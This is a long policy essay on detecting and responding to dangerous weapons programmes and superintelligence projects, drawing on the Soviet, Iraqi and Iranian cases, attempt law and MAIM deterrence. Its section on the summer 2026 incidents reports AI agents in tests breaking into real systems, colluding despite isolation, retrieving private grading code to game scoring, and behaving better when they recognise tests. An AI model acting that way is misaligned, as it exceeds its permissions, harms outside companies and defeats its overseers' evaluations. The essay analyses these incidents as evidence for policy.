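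In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which strongly suggested that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether this was true. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. Britain and the United States demanded an end to the work in March 1990, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

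Even Pasechnik, a defector who had run a laboratory, couldn't settle what the Soviet programme was able to do. He reportedly described a 20-ton stockpile of plague, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?*, but the Guardian's obituary reports that the Soviet Union apparently made such agents only in test quantities because they deteriorated in storage.

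Some Soviet planners may also have misjudged American intentions. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and Soviet officials toured its former buildings in 1972 while the Americans were converting them for cancer research. The KGB still told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was secretly continuing the work. Zilinskas thinks some military planners may have believed this. If they did, their mistake helped sustain the Soviet programme.

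### Iraq before 1991

Inspectors visited Iraq, but they looked at the wrong buildings. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and twice a year the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the facilities Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's staff. The inspectors' task was to check that Iraq was not diverting declared material, and they found nothing wrong because it was not doing so.

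Meanwhile, Iraq was building plants elsewhere to enrich uranium, and a centre for designing weapons. Outsiders learned how large the effort was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Even then, Iraq tried to hide it by leaving the enrichment plants and the weapons centre out of its declaration of April 1991, according to an FAS guide.

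A government that waited for Iraq to test a nuclear weapon would have waited too long. The scientist who had led Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s told inspectors that the country had not planned to test until it had a few weapons, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Iraq had no bomb yet; the IAEA concluded, in a summary reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that it had made major progress on a weapon but still faced significant hurdles.

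Inspection was more useful for the material it covered. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA judged that diverting the fuel would have been a "readily detectable violation". Wartime bombing stopped the programme before Iraq diverted any. But inspectors visited only twice a year, so they might not have discovered a diversion until months after it happened.

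In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept it. In 2002 American analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq still had a weapons programme.

The Soviet Union and Iraq both denied their aims, so a rule triggered only by announcements would have applied to neither. An AI company that announces its aim at least tells inspectors where to start. The inspectors would still need the right to see models and computers the company had not chosen to show them.

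### What tests of AI can show

If a model completes a task in a well-designed test, it can do that task, at least under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. And success on a test may not predict success outside it, especially if the answers were in the model's training data.

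Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, have risen quickly and depend greatly on the test setup. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading AI models scored below 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

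A regulator who tested models on ARC-AGI-3 once a year could have seen almost no ability one year and a perfect score the next. If a law had required action at 80 percent, whether GPT-6.2 Astra reached that threshold would have depended on the choice of setup. Once a model scores 100 percent, the test can't show how much better its successor is. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, and scores on some other tests have risen more slowly, but nobody knows in advance which scores will rise this fast.

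Companies' unreleased models can also be more capable than anything the public can test. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, outsiders learn what it can do six months late. The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced in November 2026 may make its products safer, but if training continues, it also widens the gap between the company's internal models and those outsiders can test. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This helps, though the companies write the assessments themselves.

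This gap matters more for superintelligence than for most products, because the danger could begin inside the laboratory, before release. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### Reasons to expect a warning

A large AI project is much harder to hide than a nerve gas laboratory. It needs tens of thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, and buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Officials can find these through sales records, grid connections and satellite pictures, often a year or more before a company finishes training a model on the chips. This evidence also arrives before any test result, and a company can't improve it by changing how a test is set up.

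The project also needs staff, and they can talk. Pasechnik was one defector in seventeen years, but he worked in a police state that shot traitors. Researchers at AI companies change jobs, publish papers and argue in public, and whistleblower laws protect some of them.

But chips and buildings are better evidence of a project's size than of its abilities. Aum's $30 million factory was the most visible part of its chemical programme and never worked, while the group made its sarin in rooms that nobody outside noticed. An AI project could surprise officials in the same way if a small team found a much more efficient method. Ordinary improvements in methods also keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability, so a project too small to matter today might matter in three years. For now, the most capable models come from very large projects, so visible evidence is still a good guide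 to who is ahead.

Weaker systems can also reveal problems before stronger ones arrive. Models that lie, cheat on tests or break into computers give developers and governments concrete examples to study while the consequences are still limited. This is probably the best reason to expect some warning about superintelligence, but the warning will help only if the problems stay visible as models improve and somebody responds to them.

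### The break-ins of summer 2026

Such a warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test.

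Other developers then reported similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta confirmed an incident of its own in August, according to CNN, and Google did so in September, according to The Indian Express.

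The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test the institute ran with cyber safeguards switched off. The institute says no harm resulted. Its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes replays of the scenario in which newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour outside them.

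These incidents are fairly encouraging on the first question, whether evidence appears before the harm. The public learned about several of them within weeks, and an outside group investigated the largest. The agents showed that they could attack real companies and work together without permission, well before anyone had built a superintelligence. However, the public relied heavily on the developers for this information, and some of it took months to emerge. In November Mowshowitz quoted an OpenAI account of a separate episode on 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

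Governments did much less with the evidence. On 16 November, about four months after the first disclosure, California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considered the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may award damages or order changes, but a lawsuit over one company's past conduct does not limit what other companies may train. In Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had not become law by early December.

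Five months is little time for a legislature, given that California took a year to enact SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Leading models went from near zero to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in about eight months, so lawmakers who start drafting only when a warning arrives may finish after models have surpassed the abilities that worried them. Japan's police had a search plan nine days after the soil results but waited another three months, until the crime they cited in the warrant occurred. Legislators could avoid that delay by deciding in advance what officials may do when, for example, a model under test breaks into an outside company's systems.

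## What happened when states used force against suspected weapons programmes

States have attacked suspected weapons programmes in other countries several times, usually because of an aim they had inferred. A military attack is the harshest response to a dangerous project abroad, where a legislature lacks the authority it has at home to decide in advance what its officials may do.

### The legal test

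The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". D'Alessandra (2026) explains in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* that a state claiming self-defence must justify itself to the Security Council.

Read strictly, Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence only once an attack has begun. Many lawyers also accept an older customary rule that allows force slightly before then. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that to justify this Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving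 no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force must also be proportionate to the threat.

Lawyers now understand imminence in two ways. On the temporal reading, an attack is imminent when it is already on its way. On the contextual reading, it is imminent when the defender has reached its last chance to prevent it, even if the attack would not come for some time. Suppose a state learns that its enemy plans to fire missiles at it in the spring, and will move them next week into bunkers that no bomb can reach. A strike this week would be unlawful on the temporal reading but might be lawful on the contextual one.

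Both readings require that somebody intends to attack, and a hostile government with a weapons programme does not meet that requirement by itself. Most states and lawyers therefore consider preventive force unlawful unless the Security Council authorises it. A panel that reported to the UN secretary-general in 2004 warned that allowing one state to use force this way would mean allowing every state to do so.

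The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy argued for a looser test of whether a threat was imminent. Lawyers had traditionally looked for visible preparations, such as an army massing at a border. The strategy proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat to the capabilities and objectives of today's adversaries", because terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might give no such sign before attacking. Under this test, a state could act even if the time and place of the attack remained uncertain.

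The argument about warning time is serious, because a rule that demands warning lets an attacker who gives none strike first. But while governments can photograph an army at a border, they have to estimate an adversary's capabilities and objectives, and those estimates are often wrong. The strategy cautioned states against using pre-emption as a pretext for aggression but offered no test for telling when they were doing so.

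### Osirak, 1981

Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and said its nuclear programme was peaceful. Israel inferred, with some reason, that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb. A Lebanese magazine had reportedly quoted him in 1975 describing Iraq's nuclear deal with France as a step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

Under that deal, France was building a large research reactor, Osirak, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. It was designed to run on highly enriched uranium, and Iraq had also bought Italian equipment that could separate small amounts of plutonium. Iraq had not yet started the reactor, and French technicians and international inspectors would have monitored it.

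On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel argued that it had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This is a last-window argument, although the deadline was the reactor's start-up rather than a planned attack on Israel. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

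The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, and concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option before the 1981 raid but had no organised weapons programme. The attack prompted Saddam to start one in secret. His government released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run it. Jafar's staff worked on enriching uranium, which they could do in buildings that foreigners did not know about. Inspectors missed this work while they checked the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, and within a decade Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

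Defenders of the raid reply that it delayed an Iraqi nuclear bomb. Iraq had none when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and in 1991 Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked the officer who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid. Braut-Hegghammer's findings partly support them. She thinks the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, though she describes its effects as mixed.

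An attack can delay a bomb and still make it more likely that a state eventually builds one. Suppose a state has a 20 percent chance of seeking a bomb and would need six years to build it. An attack raises the chance to 70 percent but extends the work to twelve years. Eight years after the attack, the chance that the state has a bomb is zero instead of 20 percent, so the attack looks like a success. After thirteen years, the chance is 70 percent instead of 20. In Iraq, the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme before anyone could see the long-term result.

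The raid also left the French fuel intact. That fuel was part of the uranium Iraq planned to divert in its 1990 crash programme.

### Iraq, 2003

Iraq denied having weapons of mass destruction in 2002, and American analysts inferred that it was lying, as it had for years before. UN inspectors had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in the 1990s, but after they left in December 1998, little information came out of the country. In their October 2002 estimate, American analysts stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The nuclear evidence included aluminium tubes that the CIA took for centrifuge parts. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets.

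President Bush applied the new strategy's reasoning to Iraq that month, saying that the United States could not wait for "the smoking gun that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". In the formal legal case, American and British lawyers instead argued that Iraq's breaches of its disarmament obligations had revived the Security Council's 1990 authorisation to use force. Most international lawyers did not accept this argument.

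Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group, a largely American and British team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. Its final report in 2004, under Charles Duelfer, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stockpiles of other banned weapons. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam meant to resume the work once the UN lifted its sanctions, though the group found no written plan. Saddam had left some doubt about his weapons because he wanted Iran to fear them.

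Analysts were roughly right about Saddam Hussein's aim but badly wrong about his capability. His aim also depended on the end of sanctions, which had not happened. Sanctions were already keeping him from a bomb, but the governments that wanted to stop him could not tell.

Estimates of deaths in the Iraq War vary widely. Iraq Body Count, which relies mainly on press and official reports, documented well over 100,000 civilian deaths from violence by the end of 2011. For *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, Hagopian and colleagues (2013) surveyed 2,000 households and estimated about 405,000 deaths beyond what pre-war rates would have produced, with an uncertainty range of 48,000 to 751,000. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers also died.

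The Congressional Research Service put American spending on the Iraq war at $815 billion by 2014. The Costs of War project at Brown University, which includes interest, veterans' care and later operations in Syria, estimated about $1.8 trillion by 2023, or $2.9 trillion with projected veterans' care up to 2050.

Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. Supporters of the Iraq war credited the invasion, although Libya had been negotiating for an end to its isolation since the 1990s. North Korea announced in April 2003 that the war had shown the need for a powerful deterrent, and it tested a nuclear device three years later. It is hard to attribute either government's behaviour to the war alone, but the war gave North Korea no reason to think it would be safe without a strong deterrent.

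### Iran, 2025

Governments agreed about much of Iran's capability but disagreed about its aim, the reverse of the pattern in 2003. By May 2025 Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, nearly 50 percent more than in February. Just Security reported that this would have been enough for nine weapons if enriched further. American military intelligence thought that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in "probably less than one week". Building a warhead would probably have taken up to six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026).

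Iran said it did not believe in nuclear weapons. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building one. American agencies had concluded that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israeli intelligence thought that Iran had secretly begun developing every component of a bomb, partly to make up for the damage Israel had done to Hezbollah, Iran's ally. It also thought that Iran would soon reach "the point of no return".

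John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, thought officials could infer very little from the absence of an order to build a weapon. He told senators that relying on it was like watching a football team march 99 yards to the one-yard line and concluding that the team did not intend to score.

Ratcliffe had a point, since enriching uranium to 60 percent is expensive and has little civilian use, which signalled that Iran wanted at least the option of a bomb. But unlike a football team at the one-yard line, a state may gain a good deal by stopping short. It can bargain over its stockpile and make enemies hesitate without incurring the penalties for building a weapon. American agencies had judged since 2007 that Iran could eventually make nuclear weapons, so it had left that option unused for about eighteen years.

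Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear and missile sites and targeting at least 14 nuclear scientists. American bombers struck the main enrichment sites on 22 June. The fighting lasted twelve days in total.

The Arms Control Association judges that the strikes probably disabled both of Iran's operating enrichment plants, and that Iran would have needed longer to make a bomb after the strikes. Most of the enriched uranium appears to have survived in tunnels at Isfahan. CNN reported that, according to a classified briefing, the tunnels were too deep for even the largest American conventional bombs.

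The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Iran then kept them out of the damaged sites. Inspectors should normally have checked Iran's highly enriched uranium every month. In February 2026 the IAEA could not say how much of it Iran still had, where it was or what form it was in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

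### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Iran reportedly offered to stop enriching uranium for several years and to accept broad inspections. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was within reach, and the two sides planned technical talks for the following week. President Trump said on 27 February that he was unhappy with how Iran was negotiating, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

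The Trump administration gave several reasons for attacking Iran, including its nuclear programme, missiles, support for armed groups and treatment of protesters. An American official told reporters that day that the threat was "ultimately their ambition to acquire nuclear weapons", and that the short-term danger came from conventional missiles. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said on 2 March that his inspectors saw no structured programme to make nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, which generally favours negotiated limits, concluded that neither the nuclear nor the missile programme posed an imminent threat to the United States.

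Trump also said that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States. American analysts predicted in 1999 that the country would probably face an Iranian intercontinental missile by 2015. That forecast was premature, and in 2025 they thought Iran might have such missiles by 2035 or later if it decided to build them.

Lawyers had disagreed about whether the 2025 strikes met the last-window test. The 2026 war was harder to defend legally. D'Alessandra quotes the Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, who had given weight to the imminence of the nuclear threat in 2025 but thought the June strikes had since reduced it. To the extent that the first attack had succeeded, it weakened the legal case for the second. D'Alessandra found no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack.

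Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefly offered another justification: Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would then retaliate against American forces, so the United States struck first. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich replied that a state cannot rely on this argument if it is meaningfully involved in the original attack, and that a state with influence over the attacker has to try to dissuade it.

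The opening strikes killed Khamenei. According to Arutz Sheva's Hebrew summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, American intelligence officials had warned Trump before the war that killing him would probably bring to power a harsher government more committed to getting a bomb. They also expected Iran to block shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and attack American bases, and it did both. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. American agencies believe Mojtaba is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, which cites The New York Times.

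Ali Khamenei had also issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and his son has made no clear public statement about it. Tehran Times' *Bombs that pushed Iran across the rubicon* argues that the two wars have made calls for a bomb mainstream in Iran, but says there is no evidence that Iran is racing to build one. The newspaper is close to the Iranian state, so it has reason to present the wars as self-defeating, but the warning American intelligence officials gave before the war was similar.

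Outsiders know less about Iran's nuclear material than they did before the strikes began. By November 2026 the IAEA had access to almost none of Iran's declared nuclear sites except the Bushehr power station, as Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*. No inspector had ever seen the plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing, and its exact location was still unconfirmed. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September.

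Fighting between Israel and Iran mostly stopped in April, but a truce between the United States and Iran collapsed in July. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that on 4 December Iran still insisted on seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, oil cost well over 30 percent more than before the war, and Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government.

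In November an Iranian official said the two wars had killed nearly 7,200 people, including 623 children, according to *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, which is Iranian state media. Earlier counts for the 2026 war alone were much lower. ARY News' *Iran reports 3,468 dead in war with US, Israel* (2026) gives an official count of 3,468 from April and a count of at least 3,636 by 7 April from HRANA, a US-based human rights group. HRANA's count included 1,701 civilians and 714 people who could have been civilians or soldiers. Thousands more people died in Lebanon and Yemen.

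Experts working for the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on the first day, which killed at least 178 civilians. One strike hit a school in Minab, and the American military denies responsibility for the other. NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) also reports that the same experts accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its treatment of its own people.

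The Iran war had cost the American military $48.3 billion by 13 November, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran war has cost US more than $48 billion, Pentagon official says*. That figure excludes harm to the world economy and damage to American bases. Business Standard's *Iran war costs surpass $48.3 billion; Pentagon yet to assess base damage* reports an estimate that one attack on the navy's headquarters in Bahrain caused at least $400 million in damage.

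### False alarms, concealment and delay

Only the Iraq war of 2003 was clearly a response to a false alarm about capability. Governments usually cannot confirm such a mistake, but the United States occupied Iraq and could search it for more than a year. The evidence suggests that Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor helped both to prevent a future bomb and to cause a weapons programme. Nobody can yet classify the attacks on Iran, partly because Iran's leaders may not have decided in 2025 whether they wanted a bomb. If Iran now builds one, supporters of the strikes will say that its leaders always meant to, and opponents will say that the strikes persuaded them.

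The invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the bombing of Iran in June 2025 interrupted inspections that might have supplied better evidence. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector in Iraq, had wanted months more for inspections, and the bombing of Iran began on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan. Inspections were the easiest way to learn more, although they would not necessarily have settled the matter. Iraq had deceived inspectors before 1991, and Iran had failed to account for nuclear material at several sites.

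Bombing gives a government a good reason to hide what it rebuilds. A strike works best against something large, fixed and hard to replace, such as a reactor. It does much less damage to uranium in a deep tunnel, and it cannot remove the knowledge of scientists who survive. Any delay is valuable only if someone uses it, for example to negotiate. Israel and the United States gained time by bombing Iran in June 2025, and negotiators were using that time when the second war began.

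Three cases are far too few to estimate how often force works, and these three are famous partly because they caused trouble. Adding a fourth would make the record of preventive force look better. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Israel said nothing about the attack in public for years, which spared Syria's government from having to respond, and Syria does not appear to have rebuilt the site.

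A fair comparison would also include attacks that governments considered and rejected. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but held off. China tested a bomb in October 1964 and has never used one in war. Holding off turned out to be the right decision, though the officials could not have been sure of that at the time.

### Force between states over AI

The same choice could arise over superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers are already deterring one another. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

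"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state close to superintelligence would frighten its rivals, because it might dominate them if it kept control of the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and covert tampering with training runs, then move to cyberattacks on power supplies and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

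Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make the arrangement safer by having states explain how they would respond to different provocations and by building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest inspections, which might make some attacks unnecessary.

MAIM has an advantage for governments that doubt superintelligence is feasible, because they can sabotage a project without proving that it would have worked. Sabotaging a training run is also much less drastic than invading a country, but the damage may not last. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them.

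*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, criticises the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate only after an attack, and it knows when it has been attacked. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, when it judges that a rival's research has gone too far. It would be acting on estimates of intentions and capability much like those that were wrong about Iraq. The strike might also fail because the developer had spread its training across many sites or copied a finished system to places the attacker had not found.

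It is also hard to decide where to draw the line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argues that rivals need clear limits, set early enough for them to notice a violation and respond. A line drawn when AI begins to improve itself may leave them too little time. A much earlier one, such as a large purchase of chips, would also catch companies that only wanted to run chatbots. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear lines. That is true, but misjudging a line during the Cold War did not by itself require a state to attack a laboratory.

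Most of these attacks would count as prevention under international law. That law would also be a problem for Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty, which lets states act on credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence or imminently intends to. The table compares that trigger with the two readings of imminence but omits the draft's requirement to try milder steps first.

| Evidence about a project in another country | Temporal reading | Last-window reading | Article XII |
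|---|---|---|---|
| It announces that it will build superintelligence | Not met | Not met | Probably not met without preparations |
| It secretly fills a warehouse with chips to train one | Not met | Very hard to argue | Met |
| It starts the training run that experts expect to succeed | Not met | Arguable if its government plans an attack with the result | Met |
| Its government is about to use the finished system to disable a rival's defences | Met | Met | Met |

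Article XII would therefore permit force in the two middle rows, where the law of self-defence mostly would not. Its drafters would say that waiting until the last row is too late, applying the Bush administration's 2002 argument to a laboratory. Their case is stronger in one respect, since a superintelligence might escape control without anyone ordering an attack. But this also makes their case harder to fit within the law of self-defence, because an accident is not an armed attack, however many people it kills.

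States that joined the treaty could consent in advance to such strikes on their own territory, though lawyers dispute how far that consent can go. The UN Charter overrides any treaty obligation that conflicts with it. For countries that stayed out, the sounder legal route would be the Security Council, which can authorise force against a threat to the peace without finding that an attack is imminent. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so a treaty they led would start with the support of two of the five permanent members it needed.

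In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the country leading in AI could avoid being attacked. Rivals who believe that AI will give the United States overwhelming power may take extreme measures to prevent that, even if they are wrong. The United States could try to convince them that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

A simple promise of restraint would not convince rivals, because nobody could hold the United States to it once it had overwhelming power. Patell and Guest think credible restraint is hardest when rivals are certain that the United States alone will gain such power. It would then take both a great deal of policy effort and technical advances. Restraint is more feasible in the more realistic situation, where rivals are unsure what the United States can do or wants to do, because a rival in doubt has less reason to risk a war.

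Opening a large data centre to foreign inspectors might persuade a rival that America was sincere, because it would put valuable secrets at risk, but it could also worry allies who wanted America to stay ahead. Saddam had a similar problem, because he needed Washington to believe that his weapons were gone and Tehran to suspect that he still had them. An American government that wanted to reassure China would also have to choose its words carefully. Renaming ordinary AI "super intelligence" in official documents, as Trump has promised to do, would make China harder to reassure.

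## Laws that forbid a purpose before the means exist

Within its own borders, a government can make it a crime to pursue a dangerous aim. Legislatures have long done this for murder, terrorism and banned weapons, and courts have decided how much a person must do, beyond having the aim, before the state may punish them.

### Attempts that could not have worked

Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have adopted in part, courts judge an attempt by the facts as the accused believed them. Someone who shoots at a pile of pillows, thinking it is his sleeping enemy, is therefore guilty of attempted murder. The Code's text appears in Open Casebook's *Inchoate Offenses*.

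According to official commentary from the Hawaii State Legislature, harmless conduct can show that a person is dangerous when considered with the intent behind it, but the law is not concerned with thought alone. Under the Code, an attempt requires a substantial step that strongly corroborates the criminal purpose. Scouting the site of the planned crime can be enough.

If Congress banned building superintelligence, a company could be guilty of attempting to build it even if nobody can. But trying to do something legal is not a criminal attempt, so a legislature that wants to punish attempts must first ban the completed act. Japanese police, for example, could not have charged Aum Shinrikyo with attempting to make sarin, because making it was not yet a crime.

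Conspiracy law can apply even earlier. It requires an agreement to commit a crime and, under the general federal statute, an overt act by one of the conspirators, which can be as innocent as renting a room. Some federal conspiracy laws, including the one for drugs, don't require an overt act. In a 2003 case where officers had already seized the drugs, the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy does not end just because the government has secretly made its goal impossible.

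Section 5.05 of the Model Penal Code lets a judge reduce the offence, or in extreme cases dismiss the charge, if the conduct is so unlikely to lead to a crime that neither it nor the accused endangers the public. The usual example is a man who tries to kill someone by sticking pins in a doll. Pennsylvania's version, in Justia's *2010 Pennsylvania Code* (2010), mentions only dismissal, while Arkansas makes the hopelessness of an attempt a defence that the accused must raise, according to PocketLaw's *Mitigation*.

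The judge has to consider the person as well as the plan, because someone who fails to make anthrax may buy a gun instead. An AI law could use a similar provision to avoid imprisoning people like Richard Seed, who announced that he would clone a human but had no obvious way to do it. Federal law has no general equivalent of section 5.05, so Congress would have to write one into the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act or let prosecutors decide whether to charge people who have no realistic chance of succeeding.

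### The Liberty City Seven

In June 2006 the FBI arrested seven men from the Liberty City area of Miami over a plot to destroy the Sears Tower in Chicago and attack FBI offices. The next day John Pistole, the bureau's deputy director, called the plot "more aspirational than operational" (Shane and Zarate, 2006, *F.B.I. Killed Plot in Talking Stage, a Top Aide Says*). In a more alarming statement, the FBI called the men a home-grown terrorist cell that had sought money, materials and weapons and had conducted surveillance.

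The men had no explosives and no real contact with al-Qaeda. The man they took for its representative was an FBI informant, who led them in an oath of allegiance. The bureau also gave them a warehouse and a camera, and they used the camera to photograph government buildings. Their leader, Narseal Batiste, had asked the informant for guns, boots and $50,000. He testified that he was only playing along to get the money.

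Prosecutors needed three trials to win convictions. The first jury acquitted one man and could not agree on the other six, and the second could not agree on any of them. In 2009 a third jury convicted five and acquitted one. Batiste received thirteen and a half years in prison, and an appeals court later upheld the convictions.

The prosecution had to prove that the men meant what they said, but not that they could have brought down a skyscraper. Batiste's defence resembled the claim that AI companies talk about superintelligence to attract investors. Two juries heard recordings of the men and failed to agree, so officials should not expect a company's aim to be obvious just because its executives have declared it. The informant's role also makes it hard to know what the group would have done if left alone.

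Criminal trials at least give the accused a jury and a high standard of proof. Lyglenson Lemorin, the man acquitted at the first trial, was a legal resident from Haiti. Immigration authorities still deported him, in proceedings that required less proof. A regulator that could refuse licences over a company's suspected aims might also need much less evidence than a prosecutor.

### Weapons defined by purpose

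Vaccine makers and weapons makers may grow the same bacteria in the same kind of tank. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention therefore forbids states to develop or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Because the treaty does not rely on a list of banned germs, it also covers agents invented later. But a violator can claim a peaceful purpose, as the Soviet programme did when it disguised weapons laboratories as vaccine research.

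American law makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt, threaten or conspire to do so. But purpose can be hard to prove. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. Possessing them was legal unless he wanted them for a weapon. Prosecutors would have had to prove that he did, so they charged him with wire fraud for misleading the supplier.

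Congress tightened the rules on transferring dangerous germs the next year. In 2001 it made possessing a biological agent a crime if no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies the type or quantity. Prosecutors could then rely on what someone possessed without having to prove what he planned to do with it.

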